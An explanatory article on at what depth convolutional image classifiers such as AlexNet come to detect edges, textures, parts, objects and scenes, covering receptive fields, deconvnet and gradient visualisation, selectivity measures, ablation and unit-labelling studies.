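# Where convolutional networks detect semantic concepts, and which networks gradient-based visualisation methods fit

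## What it means for a layer to detect a concept

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into a prediction by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which compares small windows of its input with a set of learned templates. An image classifier ends in one score for each class, such as dog, lighthouse or kitchen. Training adjusts the templates until the final scores come out right, but it doesn't specify what the layers in between should represent, so whatever they respond to is a by-product. Researchers who examine those layers usually report that early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures and parts of objects, and still later ones to whole objects or scenes.

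The remaining questions are at what depth such a network responds to each kind of concept, and on which networks gradient-based methods work. These methods measure how an output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Both questions require some technical background, and the first also requires a more precise verb than "detect".

### From pixels to a class score, and back

AlexNet is a good running example because so many later studies analysed it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, which assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), then three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input.

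A filter is a small block of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and high and three colours deep. The network lays a filter over one window of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Then it shifts the filter by a fixed step, the stride (4 pixels here), and repeats until it has covered the image. For filter $c$ at position $p$, with stride $s$, the result is

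$$a_c(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_c + \sum_{d}\sum_{q} w_{c,d}(q)\, x_d(s\,p + q)\Big)$$

where $q$ runs over the positions in the window and $d$ over the input's channels, which are the three colours at conv1 and the previous layer's maps from then on. One filter together with its map of responses is a unit, or channel; a single number in the map is an activation. The $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without some such bend between them, several convolutions in a row would collapse into one linear operation.

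Max-pooling follows some layers and keeps only the largest activation in each window of a map. AlexNet pools over 3×3 windows with a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows overlap. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the next layer less sensitive to exact position.

The last layer produces a class score $S_c$ for each class, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_i e^{S_i}$. The score is usually the better target for visualisation. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) points out that lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

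Any number $S$ that the network computes, such as the score for "dog", has a gradient with respect to the image. This gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S / \partial x_i$, one per pixel value. If the derivative at some pixel is 0.02, raising that pixel by a small amount $\delta$ raises the score by about $0.02\,\delta$. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all the derivatives in one sweep from output to input. The same sweep works for a unit in the middle of the network. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) puts a signal of 1 at the chosen activation and 0 at all others in its layer, then runs the ordinary backward pass down to the pixels.

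On the way down, each kind of layer has its own rule. At a convolution, the signal travels back along the weights that the forward pass used. At a max-pooling layer it goes only to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU with forward input $z$, an arriving signal $g$ becomes

$$g' = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Guided backpropagation and its predecessor, the deconvnet, each put a different rule in place of this last one.

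Four other designs recur in the literature. VGG (2014) stacks many 3×3 convolutions, thirteen in VGG-16. InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet (2014), runs convolutions of several sizes side by side and joins their channels. ResNet (2015) adds each block's input to its output through a "skip connection", which made it practical to train networks with a hundred or more layers. The vision transformer, or ViT (2020), cuts the image into patches and combines information across them through attention, a weighted averaging whose weights depend on what the patches contain.

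### How much of the image a unit can depend on

The receptive field of an activation, in the definition of *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is everything in the earlier layers that may affect its value. Measured in pixels of the input image, its size follows from the architecture alone, before any training. Write $k_l$ for the kernel size of layer $l$ (the width of its window), $s_l$ for its stride, $j_l$ for the spacing in image pixels between neighbouring activations, and $r_l$ for the side of the receptive field. A single pixel has $r_0 = 1$ and $j_0 = 1$. Then

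$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l .$$

A window of $k$ neighbouring activations spans $k-1$ gaps, and each gap is $j_{l-1}$ pixels wide on the image. For AlexNet with an input 227 pixels on a side, this gives:

| Layer | Kernel $k$ | Stride $s$ | Spacing $j$ (pixels) | Receptive field $r$ (pixels) | Share of image area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 0.2% |
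| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 0.7% |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 | 5% |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 67 | 9% |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 | 19% |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 | 33% |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 | 52% |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 195 | 74% |

Strides account for most of the growth in receptive field size. The 11×11 kernel of conv1 adds 10 pixels, while the 3×3 kernel of conv3 adds 32, because neighbouring activations in conv3's input are 16 image pixels apart. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, list the same sizes for the convolutional layers and pool5. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) gives different sizes for its "AlexCNN", with 47 pixels at conv2 and 151 at conv5, which are the values that 2×2 pooling windows would produce. A receptive field size quoted for "AlexNet" therefore applies to only one version of the network.

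When a dog fills the frame, each conv1 activation depends on at most a square 11 pixels wide, which might contain a stretch of the dog's outline against the background. At conv2 the square is 51 pixels wide, enough for an eye or a piece of ear. Whatever the training data, only units in the last layers can respond to the whole animal at that size rather than to a local cue. Consistent with this, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the conv1 kernels were stripes of various orientations and frequencies, and coloured blobs.

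However, the arithmetic rules out early detectors only for large objects, since a distant dog 40 pixels tall fits inside a conv2 field. A large field also does not guarantee that a unit detects objects, because a pool5 unit with a 195-pixel field could respond just to a patch of fur. *Size Matters* (2021) accordingly treats the receptive field as an upper bound on the size of the features that a layer can recognise. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared accuracy with field size across about a dozen architectures and conjectured that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for high-level recognition.

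In newer networks, receptive fields eventually grow larger than the input image, so they no longer limit how much of it a unit can use. Araujo and colleagues computed a receptive field of 212 pixels for the last layer of VGG-16 but 483 for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input. A standard vision transformer has no such limit, because every patch can use information from every other patch from the first layer on. If concepts still appear in a particular order there, the reason must be something other than receptive field size.

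Even where the theoretical receptive field does limit what a unit can detect, it overstates the area that strongly affects the unit. Luo and colleagues showed why with a one-dimensional toy network that has no ReLU and whose kernels each have two weights, all equal to one. After four layers the receptive field is five pixels wide, and the gradients at those pixels are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, because the central pixel has six routes to the output and each edge pixel has one. As layers are added, this profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, but the profile was still nearly bell-shaped in their simulations with ReLUs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured receptive fields in trained networks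 and also found them smaller than the theoretical ones.

### Three readings of "conv5 detects dogs"

The statement that conv5 detects dogs could mean that a single unit, one of the layer's 256 channels, responds strongly to dogs and weakly to everything else. It could also mean that the 256 channels together carry enough information to tell dogs from other things, or that the response in conv5 helps cause the network to output "dog". Each claim needs a different experiment to test it, and none implies another.

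Whether a single unit counts as detecting a concept depends on how one measures selectivity. Zhou and colleagues showed people the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, asked for a common theme, and calculated the share of images that fitted it. They included units above 75% in their count of concepts. Another measure, which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares the mean activation for a class $A$ with the mean for all other images, $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$. A unit can get the maximum score on both measures and still miss most examples of a concept. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one dog photograph in ten and 0 for every other image. If there are 700 dog photographs, 70 of them activate it, so its top 60 images are all dogs and its precision is 100%. The second measure is also at its maximum, 1, because its mean for all other images is 0, even though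 the unit misses nine dog photographs in ten.

Something like this happens in real networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran 721,536 photographs through AlexNet, all of which it had already classified correctly. They scored several thousand units on both measures and on standard signal-detection measures, including the hit rate (the share of images in the class that activate the unit above a threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images that do). Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. They concluded that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers.

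That conclusion seems too strong. In AlexNet they scored units against ImageNet's classes, which list dozens of dog breeds separately, so a unit that responded to any dog's face would count as a poor detector of every breed. But they are right that a set of top images is a tiny sample from the high end of a unit's activation range, and that calling a unit a "concept detector" means little without a stated criterion.

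In a weaker sense, a layer detects a concept if a simple classifier can read the concept from all of the layer's activations together. The classifier is typically a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and it is tested on new images. A hundred channels that each respond slightly more strongly to dogs can support an excellent classifier even if none of them would count as a dog detector on its own. Long and colleagues ran this kind of test on parts of objects. They marked a point on an object in a photograph, such as a cat's left eye or nose, and a linear classifier had to name the point from the activations of one AlexNet-style layer at that location. Mean accuracy over twenty object categories was 20% from conv1, 47% from conv2, 54% from conv3, 56% from conv4 and 54% from conv5.

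For comparison, SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edge directions that uses no learned network, reached 51% at its best patch size. A fair amount of what can be read out of a middle layer was therefore already easy to get without a learned network, so a read-out score needs a baseline like this before it counts as evidence of a learned concept. SIFT's scores also stayed between 44% and 51% as the patch radius grew from 10 to 160 pixels, which suggests that wider receptive fields don't fully explain the rise from conv1 to conv4.

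Selectivity and a good read-out do not show that the network uses the response, which is a causal question. For example, the next layer's weights on a dog-selective unit may be close to zero. The direct test is to set the unit's activations to zero and see whether the dog score falls. Gale and colleagues recount a dispute over whether networks rely on such units. Zhou and colleagues held that the detectors they found play an important role in recognition, whereas Morcos and colleagues reported that highly selective units were not especially important to their networks' performance. The two groups used different measures to identify selective units, so their results contradict each other less directly than they appear to. The choice of performance measure also matters, because a small drop in accuracy averaged over 1,000 classes could hide a large drop in one of them.

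### What a unit responds to, and what mattered in this image

Methods for looking inside a network can also be divided into feature visualisation, which shows what a unit responds to in general, and attribution, which shows which parts of a particular image influenced a particular output. Older literature often did not separate the two. For example, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) used "feature visualization" as the name for the whole field, from covering parts of a photograph with a grey square to synthesising new images.

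Both kinds of method can start from the same derivative. In activation maximisation, the standard form of feature visualisation, one begins with random noise, holds the weights fixed, and repeatedly nudges the image uphill,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $a$ is the chosen activation and $\eta$ a small step size. The result is a picture of something that excites the unit, with no photograph involved. In the simplest attribution method, one takes a real photograph, computes $\partial S / \partial x$ once, and displays its size at each pixel as a saliency map. Qin and colleagues note that activation maximisation works on any CNN for which one can compute the gradient, and the same holds for a plain saliency map. Guided backpropagation asks for more, because it rewrites the rule for ReLUs and so needs a network that has them.

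It is easy to confuse what a unit responds to with what influenced the network's output for a particular image. Gale and colleagues reproduce a synthetic image for one conv5 unit of AlexNet that clearly resembles a lighthouse. The image was generated to maximise the unit's response, with a constraint favouring realistic pictures because unconstrained maximisation tends to produce noise. It doesn't show what else activates the unit, or whether the unit mattered when AlexNet labelled a particular photograph "lighthouse". A saliency map for that photograph marks the pixels to which the score was sensitive, but the map for another photograph of a lighthouse may be quite different.

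The deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, does not fit neatly into either category. It is a form of attribution because it projects one activation, for one photograph, back to pixels. But to describe a unit in general, its users pick the photographs that activate the unit most strongly and look for what the projections have in common, so the description also depends on the choice of photographs.

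## An eight-layer ImageNet network projected back to pixels

The standard account of edges, textures, parts and objects comes largely from the pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained a close relative of AlexNet and traced its strongest activations back to the photographs that had caused them. Until then, researchers had mostly looked at first-layer filters, which can be displayed as small colour images. A layer 4 filter cannot be displayed this way, because its weights apply to the 384 maps of layer 3 rather than to colours.

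The network, which Qin and colleagues call ZFNet, has the same sequence of eight layers as AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs for 70 epochs (passes through the training set), which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

### From one activation to a picture

To make a picture, the method first runs a photograph through the network and records which position in each max-pooling window held the maximum. These records are called switches. The method then selects a single activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and works back down to the pixels by unpooling, rectifying and filtering.

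Unpooling restores a pooled map to its earlier size. No procedure can undo max-pooling exactly, but the switches record where each maximum came from. If a window's maximum was in its top right corner, a value of 2 arriving from the layer above goes there, and the rest of the window gets zeros.

Rectifying sets negative values in the unpooled map to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

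Filtering reuses the layer's own weights in transposed form. On the way down, one number multiplies the whole filter, and the result is added into the window beneath. If $U_c$ is the unpooled map of filter $c$, the reconstruction of channel $d$ in the layer below, at position $u$, is

$$R_d(u) = \sum_c \sum_p w_{c,d}(u - s\,p)\,\max\big(0,\, U_c(p)\big),$$

where $s$ is the stride and $w$ is zero outside the filter's window. These steps repeat, with unpooling only where the network pools, until the reconstruction has three colour channels. Zeiler and colleagues had designed the deconvnet in 2011 for learning without labels, but here it learns nothing.

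*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that the deconvnet's result is equal or close to the gradient of the chosen activation. The main difference is at the ReLUs, where the deconvnet ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative. Zeiler and Fergus mention in the 2014 conference version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that they also tried the ordinary backpropagation rule and got much less clear pictures. Clarity is a fair reason to prefer the deconvnet's pictures for display, but it doesn't necessarily make them more faithful.

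The switches also tie each picture to one photograph. According to *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a deconvnet picture therefore does not directly show what a unit has learned. Much of the detail in a sharp projection of a dog's face may come from the dog in the photograph. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argued that deconvnets partly recover the input image.

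### Repairing AlexNet's first layer

Zeiler and Fergus used the method on AlexNet before settling on their own design. AlexNet's first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Its second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. For example, a fine stripe sampled only at every fourth pixel can look like a much broader stripe that isn't in the image.

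They therefore cut the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the artefacts disappeared from the second layer. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% in their replica of AlexNet to 16.5%. They had also changed the stride in layer 2 and connected layers 3 to 5 more densely than AlexNet does, so the pictures can't account for the whole improvement.

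Zeiler and Fergus also watched the first layer during training and saw that a few filters had grown much stronger than the rest. To correct this, they scaled back any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

Zeiler won the 2013 ImageNet classification contest under the name Clarifai by averaging several large networks whose architectures he had chosen using this kind of visualisation, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). His entry had a top-5 error of 11.7%, against 13.5% for his joint entry with Fergus. This is decent evidence that deconvnet pictures help engineers find faults in early layers, but it has little bearing on whether a layer-5 unit detects dogs.

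### What excited each layer

Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and found each map's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They projected each activation separately back to pixels and placed the matching patch of the photograph beside each projection.

The layer-2 projections showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. The layer-3 maps grouped similar textures, such as mesh patterns and printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to classes, with one map for dog faces and another for birds' legs. The layer-5 projections showed whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

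The receptive-field recursion helps separate what training contributed from what the architecture imposed. For this network, it gives fields 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide in layers 1 to 5, on an image 224 pixels wide. Corners and coloured edges are about what one should expect from the 27-pixel fields in layer 2. The 107-pixel fields in layer 4 could hold a dog's face, a stretch of fur or part of a fence, so the architecture determines much less of what that layer detects. The "entire objects" in layer 5 can be at most about 139 pixels across.

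The projections helped explain one layer-5 map whose nine patches appeared to have little in common. A viewer who had only the patches would probably have looked for a shared theme in the foreground objects, but the projections highlighted the grass behind them. This example doesn't fit the sequence from edges to objects well, since grass is closer to a texture than to an object, yet the map is in the highest convolutional layer.

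Qin and colleagues later repeated the exercise on CaffeNet, a replica of AlexNet, with two randomly chosen units per layer. They described much the same progression, from small edges and corners to nearly whole objects. These ten units support the general trend but are too few to establish how common each kind of unit is.

### Tests with masked images

A convincing projection might still mark the wrong part of the photograph, so Zeiler and Fergus tested this by sliding a grey square across an image. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the network's most probable label, and the total activation of the layer-5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

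Zeiler and Fergus showed results for three photographs. In the first, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the map's projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and when the ball remained visible, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The drop in activity showed that the projection had correctly located what activated the map. Zeiler and Fergus also took such drops as validation of their other pictures, but three examples are weak evidence for that.

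The other two photographs show that the most active map in a layer need not be the one that matters most for the classification. In a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended mostly on the wheel. In a picture labelled "Afghan hound", the strongest map responded to faces, but the classifier depended on the dog. The test locates the relevant pixels but does not identify which of their properties matters. Covering a dog's face with the grey square would reduce the activity of a map that responds to a certain kind of fur, just as it would for a map that responds to dog faces.

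A further experiment asked whether the network treats the same part alike in different animals. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked, say, the left eye in each. For image $i$ they computed the change in the activations of layer $l$, $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$, where $\tilde{x}_i^l$ comes from the masked image. They kept only the signs of the changes and compared them over all pairs of dogs:

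$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} H\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big).$$

$H$ is the Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists differ. A low score means that hiding the left eye changes the same activations in the same direction in every dog.

At layer 5, the mean scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random regions. At layer 7, which is fully connected, the three parts scored 0.068 to 0.069 and random regions 0.073. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between parts, and suggested that the gap narrows at layer 7 because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

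The evidence is better for eyes than for noses, whose score (0.079 ± 0.017) overlaps with that of random regions (0.107 ± 0.017). Position could also explain part of the gap between eyes and random regions if the random masks fell in different places from dog to dog. Layer-5 activations are tied to positions, and dogs that face the camera have their eyes in roughly the same place. The 2014 version omits this experiment. The keypoint test by Long and colleagues covers twenty object categories and is firmer evidence that middle and late layers carry information about parts.

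Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, enlarged and rotated five images. Small changes altered layer-1 activations drastically but layer-7 activations much less. The final output was stable under shifts and changes of size but generally not under rotation, so "varied poses" does not include a dog turned upside down.

### Depth, training time and accuracy

The same projections, made at intervals during training, showed roughly when each layer settles. For a random subset of feature maps, Zeiler and Fergus projected the strongest activation in the training set at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64. The lower layers stopped changing within a few epochs, while the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50. Anyone who examined a partly trained network could therefore miss features that develop later. But Zeiler and Fergus judged these changes by eye, and a projection could change suddenly because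 a different photograph now produced the strongest activation.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, recorded every unit's responses to a set of images, kept the directions that explained 99% of a layer's variance, and found the linear transformation that best aligned the layer during training with its final state. They used the average correlation after alignment to measure how close the layer was to that final state. In a convolutional and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, layers did broadly settle from the bottom up, except for the very top ones.

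It is unclear why early layers stop changing before later ones. Gradients tend to shrink as they travel back to the early layers, and *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) recounts that these layers were traditionally expected to learn slowly for that reason. Some researchers now think that early layers finish first because their optimisation problem is easier. Others suspect that they stop learning because the gradients that reach them fade as the network's error falls. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists both explanations and treats the question as open.

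Zeiler and Fergus also measured how useful each layer's activations are for recognising objects in other datasets. They kept the trained network fixed up to a given layer and fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to that layer's output. They used two older photograph collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, which have about 100 and 250 object categories, and trained the classifier on 30 and 60 images per category respectively.

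| Input to the classifier | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| Layer 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| Layer 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| Layer 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| Layer 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| Layer 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| Best earlier method | 84.3% | 55.2% |

Accuracy rises at every convolutional layer and exceeds that of the best earlier method from layer 5 onward. After that it levels off on Caltech-101, while on the larger dataset layer 7 adds another six points. This is good evidence that object categories become easier to read out with depth. It does not confirm the more detailed account of what the units detect, because layer 5 could improve a classifier this much whether the layer's units responded to whole objects, parts or very specific textures.

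A layer's number doesn't determine its role either. When Zeiler and Fergus removed layers 3 and 4 from their AlexNet replica and trained the rest from scratch, top-5 error rose only from 18.1% to 22.1%. Removing the two fully connected layers before the output had about the same effect (22.4%), but removing all four layers raised the error to 50.1%. Presumably the remaining layers can learn to do much of what the removed ones did, as long as there are enough of them, but no one visualised the smaller networks to see which layers detected what.

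### How many filters fit the description

Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many maps fitted their descriptions. They showed only the nine strongest activations for each of a random subset of maps, which is the kind of sample that Gale and colleagues warned against. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge in the 2014 version that their method shows one activation at a time, so it misses what a layer's activations represent jointly.

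Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how well a network's filters detect parts of objects. They used an AlexNet that other researchers had fine-tuned to locate objects, and a dataset with outlines of 105 kinds of part, such as a cat's ear or a bicycle's wheel. They counted each peak in a filter's map as a detection of the part and scored the detections by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most instances with few false alarms. They made the test considerably more lenient by adjusting the position and size of each detection with a fitted correction, and by using a search procedure to pick the best combination of filters for each part.

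Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed a threshold of 30% average precision at layer 5. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or distinctive ones, such as wheels. The mean score of the best combinations rose steadily with depth, from 9.6% at layer 1 to 24.2% at layer 5, which agrees with the direction of Zeiler and Fergus's account. When the filters only had to find more than half of a part's instances, regardless of false alarms, 71 parts passed. The filters therefore often responded to the part, but also to many other things.

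For each object class, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had two annotators look at the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 256 layer-5 filters. A filter counted as responding to a concept if at least seven of the ten highlighted regions showed the same thing. Averaged over the 16 classes, 7% of filters responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass or road, and about 10% to something else, often a colour or texture. The annotators found no common concept for 78% of filters.

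Those percentages apply within one object class at a time. A wheel filter would probably count as "no concept" among pictures of cats, so we can't conclude that 78% of the filters are meaningless for every class. One filter responded to wheels in cars, legs in cows and paws in cats, so any single name for it is doubtful.

Annotators judged that 59 of the labelled parts had a filter, but only 34 did when measured by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the annotators seeing only the strongest activations, and suspect that Zeiler and Fergus formed their impression from the original pictures in the same way.

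Their second explanation comes from an experiment that set each filter's map to zero and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. On average, only nine of the 256 filters clearly affected the score for a given class. Of those nine, 40% responded to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. Removing the influential filters together lowered the average class score from 69.2 by 48.6 points, whereas removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. So filters that people can name are a minority in layer 5, but they are much more common among the filters the network relies on.

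The training task also mattered. In an AlexNet trained to classify objects, the mean score for parts rose from 20.0% at layer 3 to 23.2% at layer 5. In one trained to classify scenes, it rose only from 17.5% to 18.1%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that parts of objects are less useful for telling one scene from another.

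## Object detectors in a network trained only on scenes

Whole objects should be more useful than their parts for telling scenes apart, since a room with a bed in it is probably a bedroom. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues asked whether a network trained only to classify scenes develops units that detect whole objects. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. The object network was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The scene network was trained on 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection, which were labelled with 205 scene categories, such as bedroom and art gallery, but not with the objects they contained.

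Zhou and colleagues first compared the two networks by running about 200,000 photographs through both, roughly half centred on an object and half showing a scene. For each layer, they took the 100 photographs with the highest average activation. At pool2, 55 of these were object-centred photographs from ImageNet in the object network and 47 in the scene network, so the two layers responded most strongly to a similar mix of photographs. The difference became clear at conv4, and at the second fully connected layer the counts were 78 and 24.

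### Which objects a scene label depends on

Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph the scene network needed to classify it correctly. They divided a correctly classified image into regions and repeatedly deleted the region whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least. They stopped when the network misclassified the image, which left roughly the minimum it needed.

A second version of the experiment used photographs from the SUN database, in which people had already outlined and named the objects. The minimal images kept the bed in 87% of bedrooms, a bookcase in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries. They kept a wall in only 28% of bedrooms, although most photographs of bedrooms must show one. The network therefore depended much more on objects that distinguish a bedroom from other places than on objects that are merely common in bedrooms.

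This test is about the network's output, so it can't show that any single unit detects beds. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) provided that evidence by disabling one conv5 unit, whose strongest activations fell on beds, in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Accuracy dropped by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels, while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

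For more than half of the conv5 units, disabling the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Some of these drops may be due to chance, because each is the largest across 365 categories and each category had only 200 test images. But disabling the ten most important units for a category lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, whereas disabling randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

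These results do much to settle the dispute with Morcos and colleagues over selective units. A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but a good guide to the largest drop in accuracy for any one category.

### How much of the image a late unit uses

The theoretical receptive field at pool5 is 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image. To measure how much of that field matters, Zhou and colleagues took the photographs that activated a unit most strongly. They covered part of each photograph with a random patch 11 pixels wide and moved the patch across the image in steps of 3 pixels, which produced about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph.

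They ran every copy through the network and recorded how far the unit's activation changed from its value for the original. They plotted these changes by patch position to make a "discrepancy map", with high values where covering the image made a large difference. The unit's strongest activation occurs at a different place in each photograph, so they shifted each map to centre that place and then averaged the maps. The region that stood out in the average was the unit's measured receptive field.

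| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network | Measured share of theoretical area, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 14% |

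A typical pool5 unit thus depends mainly on a region about a third as wide as the image, or a tenth of its area. A lamp in a photograph of a living room fits inside such a region, but a dog that fills the frame does not, so a unit that responds to the dog probably depends on its head or some other distinctive part. The "entire objects" that Zeiler and Fergus saw in their layer 5 may also often have been smaller than the theoretical receptive field suggests.

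The measured widths are probably somewhat too small. If a unit adds up weak evidence from a large area, an 11-pixel patch hides little of it in any position, so the unit's activation hardly changes. Still, gradient-based measurements also give fields well below the theoretical size. The top layer of a residual network trained to label street scenes had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but Luo and colleagues found that the region with non-negligible gradients was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. Training therefore partly determines how much of the image a unit uses.

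However, the network trained on scenes and the one trained on objects had almost the same receptive field sizes, so field size cannot explain any difference in what their units respond to.

### Asking people to name the units

Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge each unit's top 60 images, cropped to the regions responsible. Besides describing the common theme in their own words and marking the images that didn't fit it, the workers assigned the theme to one of six levels:

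- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines
- materials and textures, such as wood
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a leg
- objects, such as a car
- scenes, such as a corridor

To check that workers were paying attention, each set included three extra images that did not belong, and workers had to mark these images before they could submit their answers. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% precision cutoff and counted in the results by level.

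Free descriptions let a worker write "dog" where ImageNet's classes would require a breed, but a unit's top 60 images still reveal little about the rest of its range. Gale and colleagues give the example of a unit in the first fully connected layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. Of its top 60 images, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it would easily pass the 75% cut. Yet 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs in their set did not activate the unit at all. They object that the 59 are a small fraction of the 1,241, but this is less telling because no top 60 could contain more than 60 of them.

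In both networks that Zhou and colleagues labelled, units that detected simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and units that detected objects and scenes were more common in the late ones. The object network had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts, with part detectors most common around conv4. At conv4 and pool5, a larger share of the scene network's units responded to objects and scenes. The scene network therefore had more object detectors, even though it was trained without object labels and the object network had learned 1,000 object categories.

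The 2014 study shows these distributions only as charts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which is mainly about labelling units automatically, gives counts for the scene-trained AlexNet. The counts are based on the workers' descriptions, after other workers had checked whether each was valid.

| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
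|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Object units make up 2% of all units at conv1, 28% at conv3 and 45% at conv5. They are already the largest group at conv3, where the measured field is only about 52 pixels wide. This is plausible because many objects in photographs of scenes are small. Unlike the 2014 categories, the categories here have no level for regions and surfaces, so some of the "object" units may respond to things like road or grass.

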